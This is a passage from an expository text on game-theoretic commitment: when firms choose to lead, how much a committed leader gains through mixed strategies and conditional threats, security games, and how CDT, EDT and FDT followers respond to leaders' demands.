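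Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) let the firms choose when to move. In one of their two models, each firm announces whether it will move early or late, without knowing the other's announcement. Both must keep to their announcements when they then set quantities or prices. If they choose the same period, they play the simultaneous game. In our two markets, each firm's profit depends on the announcements as follows.

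| | The other firm moves early | The other firm moves late |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantities: move early** | $16.00 | $18.00 |
| **Quantities: move late** | $9.00 | $16.00 |
| **Prices: move early** | $32.00 | $32.14 |
| **Prices: move late** | $33.15 | $32.00 |

A firm that sets quantity does better by moving early whatever its rival does, so both firms move early, neither leads, and each earns $16. *Stackelberg versus Cournot Equilibrium* (1999) finds that simultaneous play is the usual result for such firms under much weaker assumptions about demand and cost, although one firm can lead under some more restrictive conditions. Firms that set prices want to move at different times, so there are two equilibria, one with each firm leading. Each firm would rather follow, but both do better in either order than if they moved together.

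The order of moves is clear in games where one player's best response rises with the other's choice while the other player's best response falls. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann apply their results to contests, such as lobbying, in which two rivals spend effort to win a prize. Near the equilibrium, the favourite works harder when the underdog does, while the underdog eases off when the favourite works harder. Their theorem implies that the underdog will lead. By committing to a modest effort, it gets the favourite to ease off as well, and both save effort. If the favourite led, it would work harder to discourage the underdog, so the underdog prefers not to follow.

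Hamilton and Slutsky's other model is closer to Schelling's concerns, because a firm doesn't know whether its rival is also committing. Each firm either commits to a quantity in the first period or waits to see what the other has done. Schelling had already noticed the danger that both sides might commit. In our quantity market, if both firms commit to 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. If only one commits to 6, it earns $18 and the other earns $9. If both wait, they choose simultaneously in the second period and earn $16 each.

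Suppose a firm thinks its rival will commit to 6 units with probability p and will otherwise wait. The firm earns an average of 18 × (1 − p) dollars by committing to 6 units and 9p + 16 × (1 − p) dollars by waiting. Committing is better only if p is below 2/11, or about 18%. Compared with waiting, it earns the firm $2 more if the rival waits but $9 less if the rival also commits, so the firm needs to be fairly sure that its rival will wait.

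This model has two equilibria in which one firm leads and the other waits, and a third in which both commit to 4 units at once. Hamilton and Slutsky set the third aside because a firm does at least as well by waiting as by committing to 4. To decide which firm leads, van Damme and Hurkens give the firms different costs and ask which equilibrium carries less risk. Suppose making a unit costs one firm $1 and the other nothing, and each can only wait or commit to its best quantity as leader. The lower-cost firm will commit if it thinks the chance that the other also commits is below about 21%, while the higher-cost firm needs that chance to be below about 16%. The lower-cost firm gains more by leading and will accept a greater risk to do so. Van Damme and Hurkens show that it also leads when firms can commit to any quantity.

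The low-cost firm also leads in van Damme and Hurkens's price model, although both firms would rather follow. The high-cost firm gains more by following, so it holds out longer and the low-cost firm gives in. This result is less secure than the one for quantities because it depends on how the firms form their expectations. If each firm could only wait or commit to its best price as leader, the same test of risk would pick the high-cost firm as leader. Van Damme and Hurkens argue that this simpler game misstates the risks the firms face.

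Uncertainty about demand gives firms another reason to wait, since a firm that commits early can't adjust when it learns more. Sadanand and Sadanand (1996), whose work van Damme and Hurkens summarize, found that two similar firms both move late when this uncertainty is large. With one large firm and many small ones, the large firm committed and the small ones stayed flexible, because each was too small to influence the market by committing.

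These models predict a leader more often than experiments produce one. Santos-Pinto (2007), in *Making Sense of the Experimental Evidence on Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Markets*, reports that when laboratory subjects choose their own timing, they most often play as if they had moved simultaneously.

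## How much of the surplus a committed leader can take

In the quantity market, the leading firm earns $18 and the follower $9. The most the two firms could earn together is $36, by selling 6 units in total at $6 each, so the leader gets half of the maximum. It can do better if it can commit to choose among several actions with set probabilities, or to a rule for responding to what the follower does.

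In Conitzer's two-by-two game, committing to D raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2, and committing to the best random mix of U and D raises it to 2.5. If the leader can also see the follower's action before choosing its own, committing to the right rule for responding raises its payoff to almost 3, the two players' highest combined payoff in any cell of the table.

### One fixed action

Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, measures the value of a commitment as the leader's payoff with it divided by the leader's payoff without it. This ratio is 2 for committing to D in Conitzer's game and 1.125 for leading in the quantity market. Letchford shows that the ratio has no upper limit, even in two-by-two games. Suppose Conitzer's payoffs change as follows.

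| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Leader plays D** | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

U still beats D whatever the follower does, now by 0.01. Without a commitment, the leader therefore plays U, the follower plays L, and the leader gets 0.01. A leader committed to D gets 0.99, which is 99 times as much, and replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can make this ratio arbitrarily large. The follower gets 1 in both cases.

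Commitment can multiply a leader's payoff by a large factor without giving it a large share of the surplus. For example, if we replace the 0.99 in the table with 0.02, committing to D doubles the leader's payoff, but only from 0.01 to 0.02.

Committing to a single action is often not the leader's best option. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, prove that if a single action is the best commitment, then that action and the follower's response to it form a Nash equilibrium. Their proof covers two-player games with finitely many actions and no accidental ties in the payoffs. In Conitzer's game, if the leader commits to D, the follower plays R, and the leader would then rather play U. Adding a small chance of U raises the leader's average payoff while the follower still prefers R, so D alone is not the best commitment.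 In the games the proof covers, if the best commitment gives the leader more than every equilibrium does, it must be randomized.

The quantity market works differently because the follower can change its output by any amount, so it responds to every small change in the leader's plan. As long as the price stays above zero, it responds only to the leader's average output. Suppose the leader tosses a coin to choose between 4 units and 8. The average is 6, so the follower still makes 3. The leader earns $20 when it makes 4 units and $8 when it makes 8, an average of $14 instead of the $18 it earns by committing to 6. Randomizing doesn't help the leader here, and $18 is the most it can get without making its output depend on the follower's.

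### Committing to odds

In Conitzer's game, suppose the leader commits to playing U with some probability and D otherwise. The follower learns the probability but not the action drawn. It gets 1 from L if the leader plays U, and 1 from R if the leader plays D, so it plays L when U is more likely and R when D is more likely.

| Leader's chance of playing U | Follower's average from L | Follower's average from R | Follower plays | Leader's average |
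|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | R | 2 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | R | 2.25 |
| 49% | 0.49 | 0.51 | R | 2.49 |
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.49 | L | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | L | 1 |

As long as the follower plays R, the leader gets 3 from U and only 2 from D, so it raises the probability of U as close to 50% as it can without making the follower switch to L. Its payoff then approaches 2.5. The follower still got 1 when the leader committed to D, but it gets only about 0.5 under this mixed commitment, because the leader plays U just often enough to leave the follower barely willing to play R.

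A leader can earn far more by committing to a mixed strategy than to any single action. If the 0.99 in the table is replaced with 0.02, a leader who commits to playing U just under half the time gets almost 0.51, while one who commits to D gets 0.02.

The inspection game of von Stengel and Zamir is a more practical example. An inspector decides whether to check on someone who may comply with a rule or cheat.

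| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

The inspector loses 1 by inspecting a player who complies, 6 by catching a cheater, and 10 if cheating goes undetected. The other player gets 0 by complying, gains 10 by cheating undetected, and loses 90 if caught. If both choose at once, neither can settle on a single action. An inspector who expected compliance would not inspect, and the other player would then cheat. In the only equilibrium, the inspector inspects 10% of the time, so cheating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as complying. The other player cheats 20% of the time, which makes the inspector indifferent about inspecting. The inspector's average payoff is −2.

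If the inspector commits to inspecting slightly more than 10% of the time, cheating becomes worse than complying, so the other player always complies. Each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, so the inspector's expected payoff is about −1/10. Committing to inspect every time would also secure compliance, but the inspector's payoff would be −1.

The inspector behaves almost exactly as it did without the commitment. Before, the follower had to cheat now and then or the inspector would have stopped inspecting. A committed inspector keeps inspecting even though it knows it will find nothing. The follower averages 0 either way, so this commitment, unlike the one in Conitzer's game, does not reduce the follower's payoff.

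A mixed strategy is harder to make known than a single action because the follower has to learn its probabilities. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, the gain from committing may also vanish if the follower must pay even a small amount to observe the leader's choice.

### Why the right odds never cost the leader anything

Von Stengel and Zamir's main theorem is that, apart from ties, a leader who commits to the best odds for its actions gets at least as much as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from known odds and privately tells each player its own part, and each player does best to obey.

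The idea of the proof applies to any correlated equilibrium. If the mediator recommends R to the follower, the follower can work out the odds of each of the leader's actions, because it knows how the mediator draws the pairs. R must be a best response to those odds, or the follower wouldn't obey. The same holds for every other recommendation. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over these recommendations, so at least one of them is as good for the leader as the average. Without the mediator, the leader can commit to the odds that go with that recommendation, and the follower's best response is still the recommended action. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the follower learns nothing about the leader's action from the recommendation.

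The proof assumes that the follower picks the action the leader wants when several are equally good. In the inspection game, the follower is indifferent when the leader inspects exactly 10% of the time. The leader can usually break such a tie by giving up a little of its payoff, as when it inspects 10.1% of the time. It can't do this if the follower gets the same from two actions whatever the leader does. Suppose the leader gets 5 if the follower plays L and 0 if it plays R, while the follower always gets 1. The leader may then get anything from 0 to 5, with or without a commitment. Von Stengel and Zamir therefore state their result for ranges of payoffs. The lowest and highest payoffs the leader might get with a commitment are at least as high as its lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs, respectively, in simultaneous play.

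In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a leader gains nothing by committing to the odds of playing each move, because its payoff is the same as when both players choose at once. Leonardos and Melolidakis point out that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined the value of these games using a leader who chooses its odds first and a follower who sees the odds but not the move drawn.

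Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the leader has to know the follower's payoffs to find the best odds to commit to, while the follower only has to see those odds and choose what is best for itself. In simultaneous play, the follower would also have to know the leader's payoffs to predict what the leader will do.

### Committing to a rule

A leader that commits unconditionally must carry out its commitment whatever the follower does, even if this hurts the leader too. The leading firm could drive the follower's profit to zero by making 12 units, but the price would then be zero and the leader would also earn nothing. With a conditional commitment, the leader inflicts the harm only if the follower disobeys.

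Write v(a, b) for the follower's payoff when the leader plays a and the follower plays b. If the follower plays b, the worst the leader can do to it is the smallest v(a, b) over all the leader's actions. The follower can pick the b for which this worst case is least bad. The result is the follower's guarantee,

g = max over b of [ min over a of v(a, b) ].

The leader cannot push the follower's payoff below g, because the follower can always play the action that secures g. But the leader can reach any outcome that gives the follower more than g. It promises to play its part of that outcome if the follower plays its own, and threatens to answer any other action with the response that is worst for the follower. Disobeying then gives the follower at most g, so a best-responder obeys. The leader can therefore get as close as it likes to the outcome it likes best among those that give the follower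 at least g.

In Conitzer's game, the leader can hold the follower to 0 by answering L with D and R with U, so 0 is the most the follower can guarantee itself. Suppose the leader instead commits to answering L with D, and R with U 99% of the time and D 1% of the time. The follower then gets 0 from L and an average of 0.01 from R, so it plays R, and the leader gets 2.99 on average.

The same method improves on Schelling's threat and promise in the game with actions X and Y, which brought the leader 4. The follower got 4 for playing Y and would have got 1 for playing X, so the promise was far larger than needed to make it choose Y. If the leader keeps the threat but promises to answer Y with A only 26% of the time and with B otherwise, the follower still expects 1.04 from Y, so it plays Y and the leader gets 4.74 on average.

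In the quantity market, the leader could commit to flooding it unless the follower stays out. If the follower makes nothing, the leader makes 6 units and earns $36. If the follower makes anything, the leader makes 12 units and the price falls to zero. The follower earns nothing either way, so it has no reason to prefer staying out, and the leader might let it make a tenth of a unit. The leader then makes 5.9 units, and at a price of $6 it earns $35.40 and the follower 60 cents. The leader earns $16 in simultaneous play, $18 with an unconditional commitment, and as much as $36 with a conditional one.

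The firms earn $32 together in simultaneous play and could earn at most $36, so the surplus from cooperating is $4. The threat gains the leader $20, which is the whole surplus plus the $16 the follower would have earned if nobody had committed. The leader can take more than the surplus because it can threaten to leave the follower worse off than in simultaneous play. In the ultimatum game, the proposer can take at most the surplus, because a responder who refuses is no worse off than before the game.

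### How often a threat can fail

This depends on the follower obeying. If the follower produces anyway and the leader carries out its threat, the leader earns nothing instead of the $16 it could have earned without a threat. If the threat works, the leader earns $20 more than it would have without one. If the follower ignores the threat with probability p, the threat raises the leader's expected profit when 20 × (1 − p) > 16p, or p < 5/9, so it can be worth making even if it fails slightly more often than it works.

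In general, a threat raises the leader's expected payoff if the chance of failure is below (S − N)/(S − F), where S is the leader's payoff if the follower heeds the threat, F is its payoff if the follower doesn't, and N is its payoff without a threat. In one of Letchford's games, the follower can play right, which gives both players 0.99, or left, which lets the leader choose between two outcomes. One gives the leader 0.01 and the follower 1, and the other gives the leader nothing and the follower 0.49. Without a threat, the follower plays left and the leader takes the 0.01. If the leader commits to answering left with the second outcome, the follower plays right, which lowers its own payoff by only 0.01 and raises the leader's by 0.98. Carrying out the threat would lower the leader's payoff by just 0.01, so making it is worthwhile even if the follower ignores it 98 times in 100.

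An unconditional commitment can leave the leader worse off than no commitment. If the leader commits to making 6 units but the follower ignores this and makes its usual 4, the price is $2 and the leader earns $12, instead of the $16 it would earn without a commitment.

| Chance that the follower ignores the leader | "Stay out or I flood the market" | Commitment to 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $36.00 | $18.00 |
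| 10% | $32.40 | $17.40 |
| 30% | $25.20 | $16.20 |
| 50% | $18.00 | $15.00 |
| 70% | $10.80 | $13.80 |

The milder commitment, to a fixed output, stops being worthwhile at a lower rate of defiance than the threat does. The leader gains only $2 if the follower goes along and loses $4 if it doesn't, so the leader breaks even when the follower ignores the commitment a third of the time. If the follower is equally likely to ignore either commitment, the threat is better whenever either is worth making. But a follower may well be more likely to defy a threat that leaves it nothing than a fixed output that leaves it $9, so the leader has to compare two different chances of failure. A leader who was sure of getting $18 from the fixed output would make the threat only if it expected the threat to work more than half the time.

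Each percentage point of doubt about the follower costs 36 cents to a leader who relies on a threat, but only 6 cents to one who commits to 6 units. The threatening leader can reduce this risk by asking for less. Suppose it makes 4.5 units and lets the follower make 1.5. The price is still $6, the leader earns $27 and the follower earns $9. The threat can then be milder, since it only has to keep a disobedient follower's earnings just below $9. If the follower makes 4 units instead, the leader needs to make only a little over 5.75. The price falls to about $2.25, the follower earns just under $9, and the leader still earns nearly $13.

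This milder threat is worth making as long as the follower ignores it less than about 78% of the time, if a disobedient follower always makes 4 units. But when it works, it brings in $9 less than the harsh threat. Suppose a follower would heed the harsh threat 70% of the time and the mild one 95% of the time. The leader expects $25.20 from the harsh threat and about $26.30 from the mild one, so it chooses the mild threat and leaves the follower $9. If the follower is certain to best-respond, the harsh threat works every time, and the leader has no reason to leave the follower more than a few cents. The leader gains about $10 from the follower's predictability, and the follower loses nearly all of its $9.

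### How large the gain is across whole classes of games

Letchford finds that the factor by which commitment can raise the leader's payoff has no upper limit in many classes of games, including two-by-two games, symmetric games, games in which players take turns and see every move, and a simple kind of security game. The gain can be unlimited whether the leader commits to a single action or to probabilities over several actions. Committing to probabilities can also give the leader a payoff that is larger by an unlimited factor than committing to a single action.

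These are extreme cases in the leader's favor, and we can infer little from them about a typical game. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) therefore also study randomly drawn games in *On the value of commitment*. If every payoff in a two-by-two game is an independent random draw, one can count the cases directly.

- In half of the games, the follower has the same best response to both of the leader's actions. No commitment changes what it does, and the leader gains nothing.
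- In an eighth, the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. A commitment lets the leader pick the one it prefers, but the leader can't do better than that.
- In another eighth, the only equilibrium has both players randomizing, as in the inspection game. Committing to odds always gains the leader something.
- In the remaining quarter, one of the leader's actions beats the other whatever the follower does, as in Conitzer's game. The leader gains in somewhere between a sixth and a half of these games.

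Committing to a mixed strategy beats every equilibrium in a sixth to a quarter of such games. Only one game in 24 is like Conitzer's, where committing to the dominated action with certainty beats the only equilibrium. Commitment has more scope to help in larger games, because the follower is less likely to have one response that is best against everything the leader might do.

In some classes of games, the gain is limited. Letchford studies drivers who choose routes through a road network, where the cost of each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. With n drivers, commitment can cut the leader's cost by a factor of at most n. The leader's cost is lowest when it drives its best route alone. It can always choose that route, and even if all the other drivers use every road on it, the route costs only n times as much.

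An example with two drivers shows how the leader gains by committing to a route. The leader normally takes a short road to the town of B, which costs 0.02, and then a main road, which costs each driver 1 if one uses it and 2 if both do. The follower can drive to A for 2, take a short road from A to B, which costs each driver 0.02 per driver on it, and continue on the main road. It can also take a direct road that costs 4.03. If the leader takes its usual route, the follower's trip by the main road costs 2 + 0.02 + 2 = 4.02, so the follower goes that way and the leader's trip costs 2.02. The leader can instead commit to a detour through A, which adds 0.02 to its own trip. The short road from A to B would then cost the follower 0.04, bringing its trip by the main road to 4.04, so it takes the direct road. With the main road to itself, the leader nearly halves its cost to 1.04, while the follower's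 rises by only 0.01.

Letchford proves that the limit rises to n² if costs grow with the square of the number of drivers, and that there is no limit, even with two drivers, if costs can be any increasing function of traffic.

A similar limit applies to contests over several battlefields. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who divide fixed budgets among battlefields, each winning a share of a battlefield's value equal to its share of the spending there. A player can always copy the other's proportions and win a share of the total value equal to its share of the combined budgets. With equal budgets, a player gets at least half the total value without committing, so committing can at most double its payoff. A leader with twice the follower's budget gets at least two-thirds without committing, so it can gain at most 50%.

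The actual gains can be much smaller. In one example, the leader values two battlefields at 1 and 5, and the follower values them at 1 and 0.5.

| | Leader's payoff, choosing at once | Leader's payoff, committing first | Follower's payoff, choosing at once | Follower's payoff, after the leader commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has half the follower's budget | 2.161 | 2.458 | 1.223 | 1.079 |
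| Leader has twice the follower's budget | 4.889 | 4.915 | 0.611 | 0.657 |

The poorer leader gains about 14% at the follower's expense. The richer leader gains only 0.5%, and the follower gains more than 7%, because the leader moves money out of the battlefield the follower prefers.

Liu and colleagues also show that the gain can grow without limit as the leader's budget shrinks relative to the follower's. Their example seems mistaken, because the follower in it cares almost nothing about one battlefield, and the leader could then at most roughly double its payoff. The claim does hold if the follower prizes a battlefield that the leader hardly cares about. Suppose the leader has $1 and the follower $100. Both put the same value on the second battlefield, but the follower values the first 50,000 times as much as the second. If they choose at the same time, the leader puts everything on the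 second battlefield. The follower takes the first for next to nothing and spends nearly all of its $100 on the second, leaving the leader about 1/101 of it. If the leader instead commits 50 cents to each, the follower spends all its money on the first, where even a small share is worth a great deal to it. The leader then wins the whole second battlefield, 101 times its earlier share and the most it can gain with these budgets.

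### Security games

In a security game, a defender has too few guards to cover every target and an attacker picks one target to hit. These games have had the most practical use. The ARMOR system began scheduling checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007, and the Federal Air Marshal Service uses a similar system to assign marshals to flights. Both systems assume that the attacker watches the pattern and then responds as well as he can.

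Korzhyk and colleagues study a defender who can't tell whether the attacker is watching. They prove that the best randomized strategy to commit to is also part of a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided that a guard who can cover a group of targets may also cover just some of them. The defender can then use this strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. When the condition failed in their experiments, the strategy was still almost always an equilibrium strategy, but often it was not if the attacker could hit several targets at once.

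Commitment can still help the defender in security games. Letchford gives an example with two targets and one guard, in which an attack on the first target hurts the defender badly even if the guard is covering that target.

| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender covers target 1** | 0.01, 0 | 0.5, 1 |
| **Defender covers target 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If they choose simultaneously, the defender covers each target half the time, the attacker hits target 1 about 98% of the time, and the defender's expected payoff is about 0.02. If the defender commits to covering target 1 slightly more than half the time, the attacker switches to target 2, and the defender gets about 0.75. As in the inspection game, the defender hardly changes its own behaviour. It gains because the attacker is no longer indifferent between the targets and chooses the one the defender prefers.

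### What the follower always keeps

If the leader commits to an action or to odds over actions, the follower can protect itself by randomizing. In Conitzer's game, a follower who tosses a coin between L and R gets 0.5 on average against any such commitment, so a best-responder gets at least 0.5. The leader's best odds hold the follower to almost exactly that. A leader who commits to a rule can respond to how the coin landed, so randomizing doesn't protect the follower, and the leader can take nearly all of the 3.

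The follower is therefore guaranteed at least as much against a leader who can't see its action as against one who can. An unconditional leader often leaves the follower with well above this minimum. In the quantity market the minimum is zero for both kinds of commitment, but a leader who commits to a fixed output leaves the follower $9, because it can't push the follower any lower without reducing its own profit.

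Some followers do better than they would in simultaneous play, such as the one facing a richer leader over two battlefields. The follower also gains in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each claim between $2 and $100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the player who claimed less gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, and in the only equilibrium both claim $2. If the leader commits to claiming $100, the follower does best by claiming $99, so the leader gets $97 and the follower $101. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate the best probabilities for the leader to commit to and find that both players then earn the same amount, with a total close to the maximum. The result is also close to what people do in experiments.

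A leader in the quantity market can leave the follower with nothing, because their interests are opposed and the leader can flood the market. The follower keeps more only if it has some action whose payoff the leader can't affect. If it could earn $5 by using its factory for something else, no rule the leader set could leave it with less than $5.

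## Why a leader would choose a causal best-responder as its follower

A firm that threatens to flood the market can keep nearly all of the $36 if its follower is certain to heed the threat, but it has to ask for less the more it doubts that the follower will. A leader who could pick its follower would therefore want one whose reply it could be sure of. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) looks like a good choice, because once the leader has bound itself, such an agent treats the commitment as a fact and chooses its best reply. Agents that reason in other ways often do the same, so we need to see where they differ.

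### Three ways to evaluate an act

Decision theorists broadly agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, or expected payoff. They disagree about how to calculate the probability of each outcome if the agent performs the act. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent sees a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both.

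- An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) asks which act would be the best news. If it takes only the closed box, the predictor probably foresaw this, so it expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, it expects only $11,000. It takes the closed box.
- A CDT agent asks what its act would cause. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. It takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.
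- An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which answer its decision procedure should give, wherever anyone runs that procedure. The predictor ran a model of it, so a different answer would have meant a different prediction. The agent compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes the closed box.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write the three rules in a common form, where V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and a is the act.

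EDT: choose the a with the highest E[ V | x, a ]

CDT: choose the a with the highest E[ V | x, do(a) ]

FDT: choose the a with the highest E[ V | do(F(x) = a) ]

E[ V | … ] is the average value of V given whatever comes after the bar. An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence and revises all its beliefs accordingly. The term do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that an agent imagines setting its act to a, changing only what that act would cause. F is the FDT agent's own decision function, so this agent imagines F giving the answer a to the observation x, both in its own reasoning and in a predictor's model of it. EDT and CDT agents take x as settled and choose the best act from there, while an FDT agent asks what F should answer to x, including when that answer affects whether x is observed at all.

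FDT, which belongs to a family that its supporters call logical decision theory (LDT), is the least developed of the three. Nobody has a good method for working out what would follow if a mathematical function gave a different answer from the one it actually gives, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that such a method exists, since in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement.

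### The argument for a causal follower

Suppose a leader in the ultimatum game commits to keeping $9 of the $10. There is an argument that this leader should want a CDT follower.

1. The leader has already bound itself, and the follower knows this.
2. Nothing the follower does now can cause the leader to have made a different demand.
3. A CDT follower therefore holds the demand fixed, compares $1 with nothing, and accepts.
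4. The leader can work all of this out before it binds itself.
5. So it binds itself to keeping $9, and it gets $9.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out David Lewis's version of CDT. The agent lists the hypotheses about what each of its acts would bring about, gives each hypothesis a probability that doesn't depend on what it chooses, and averages each act's value over them. The follower has only one hypothesis left, that accepting brings $1 and refusing brings nothing.

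The follower may know that it would have received a better offer if it were the sort of agent that refuses, but this doesn't affect its choice. The leader can even tell the follower that it demanded $9 only because it knew the follower would accept, and the follower will still accept.

The follower also does not benefit from saying beforehand that it will refuse, unless it binds itself before the leader does, which would make it the leader.

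### Which of these virtues come from CDT

Little in this argument is peculiar to CDT. A leader's ideal follower has several useful traits, and most of them come from somewhere else.

| What the leader wants | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| To know what the follower values | The follower's goals, which CDT leaves open |
| No spite and no concern for fairness | The follower's goals again |
| No mistakes | Skill at carrying out whatever rule it follows |
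| A reply the leader can check in advance | Code that the leader can read, or copies it can test |
| No interest in why the leader committed | CDT, and often EDT |

A CDT agent with different goals can be a bad follower. Schwarz points out that an agent can refuse blackmail and still follow CDT if it would rather ruin the blackmailer along with itself than submit. It can refuse low offers for the same reason. Suppose the follower values every dollar it denies the leader at 20 cents. Refusing an offer of $1 costs the leader $9, which is worth $1.80 to this follower, so it refuses. It will refuse any offer below about $1.67, so a leader who mistakes it for a purely selfish agent and offers less gets nothing.

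A follower's reply is easier to check when the follower is software. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that anyone who knows the source code of a deterministic program, one that always responds to the same input in the same way, can predict it perfectly, whatever decision theory it follows. A leader who has only watched the program can predict less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines *strong* predictability as an observer's ability to rule out every choice but one in a new situation, and *weak* predictability as the ability to rule out at least one. Behaviour in familiar situations may guarantee neither. If the follower can only accept or refuse, ruling out one reply leaves only the other, but a leading firm that wants to know its rival's exact output must rule out every other quantity.

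One drawback of testing copies is that it can give even a CDT agent a reason to refuse. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that if a simulation resembles an AI's usual surroundings, the AI may not be able to tell whether it is inside one.

Suppose the leader shows a copy of the follower a demand for $9. If the copy accepts, the leader makes the same demand of the real follower. If the copy refuses, the leader demands only $5. A follower that sees the $9 demand doesn't know whether it is the copy. If it is, refusing will cause the real follower to get $5 instead of $1. If it is the real follower, refusing loses it $1. As long as the copy wants the real follower to do well and expects the real follower to accept, refusing is better under CDT if the chance of being the copy is more than one in five. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024)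 examines how far this kind of reasoning can lead CDT agents to do what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

### When the leader acts on a prediction

So far the follower has known the demand, and how the leader chose it has not mattered to a CDT follower, though it does matter to an FDT follower. Suppose the leader first predicts whether the follower would accept $1, and its prediction is correct with probability r. The leader demands $9 if it expects acceptance and $5 if it expects refusal.

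Suppose the leader predicts the follower's policy correctly with probability r. A follower whose policy is to accept $1 gets $1 when the leader predicts correctly and $5 when it doesn't, an average of r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. A follower whose policy is to refuse $1 gets $5 when the leader predicts correctly and nothing when it doesn't, an average of 5r. Refusing is better if 5r > 5 − 4r, or r > 5/9.

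| Leader's accuracy | Follower that refuses $1 earns | Follower that accepts $1 earns | Leader earns from the refuser | Leader earns from the accepter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.50 | $3.00 | $2.50 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $3.75 | $2.00 | $3.75 | $8.00 |
| 90% | $4.50 | $1.40 | $4.50 | $8.60 |
| 100% | $5.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $9.00 |

If the leader's prediction is right nine times in ten, the leader earns $4.10 more on average from a follower that would accept the $9 demand than from one that would refuse it. A CDT agent facing that demand still accepts, because the prediction has already been made and $1 is better than nothing.

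An EDT agent also accepts the low offer. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* (Arbital was a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed) explains that once an EDT agent has seen the offer, its reply is no longer evidence about which offer it will get. An FDT agent that has seen the offer still counts the effect of its answer on the leader's prediction, and it refuses if the leader is accurate enough. When the leader has predicted wrongly, refusing costs the FDT agent a dollar that a CDT or EDT agent would have taken.

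EDT and CDT agents respond differently to a leader who predicts accurately if they have to answer before seeing the demand. A CDT agent still reasons that the leader has already chosen and that being willing to take $1 can only help, so it accepts. For an EDT agent, refusing $1 is now good evidence that the leader has demanded $5, so it refuses.

| Situation | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower sees a $9 demand that the leader would have made of anyone | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
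| The follower sees a $9 demand that rests on a prediction | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| The follower answers before it sees a demand that rests on a prediction | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

A leader that ignores predictions gets the same payoff from all three kinds of follower. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* illustrates this with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. Two players each name an amount, and both get what they named if the total is at most $10. An LDT agent matched with the rock does best by naming $1, since a policy of always refusing would earn it nothing, so the rock gets $9.

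Suppose a follower can't tell which kind of leader it faces, and a share k of leaders predict perfectly while the rest demand $9 from everybody. Always refusing $1 earns the follower $5 × k on average and always accepting earns $1, so refusing is better if more than one leader in five predicts.

An FDT follower's reply therefore depends on why it thinks the leader made the commitment. Leaders usually have a reason for committing to demand $9, and a leader who did so because it expected the follower to give in has in effect predicted the follower's choice. The leader would have to persuade an FDT follower that it would have demanded $9 whatever it expected the follower to do. A CDT follower only needs to know that the commitment is real, which is its main advantage to a leader.

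The refuser's 5r also assumes that the leader's prediction depends on what the follower is like. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) separates predictors that use only background facts, such as a person's age, sex and education, from those that also use things affected by how the person decides, such as eye movements or brain activity. A leader who judged an AI only by the company that made it would be a predictor of the first kind. It might be highly accurate, but it would make the same demand of an AI that departed from the company's usual pattern and refused $1, and that AI would lose the dollar. A leader who read the AI's code would notice that it refuses.

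### Leaders who would rather face someone else

Some leaders would do better with a different follower. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Derek Parfit's case of a driver who finds someone dying in the desert. She offers to take the person to town for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the person is lying about paying.

Once a CDT or EDT agent is safely in town, it has nothing to gain by paying. Both know this about themselves, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so it gets the ride, and the driver is $1,000 better off than with either of the others (assuming the trip costs her nothing). A CDT follower suits a leader who wants a concession now. It is much less suitable when the leader has to act first and trust the follower to keep its word, unless the follower can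 bind itself.

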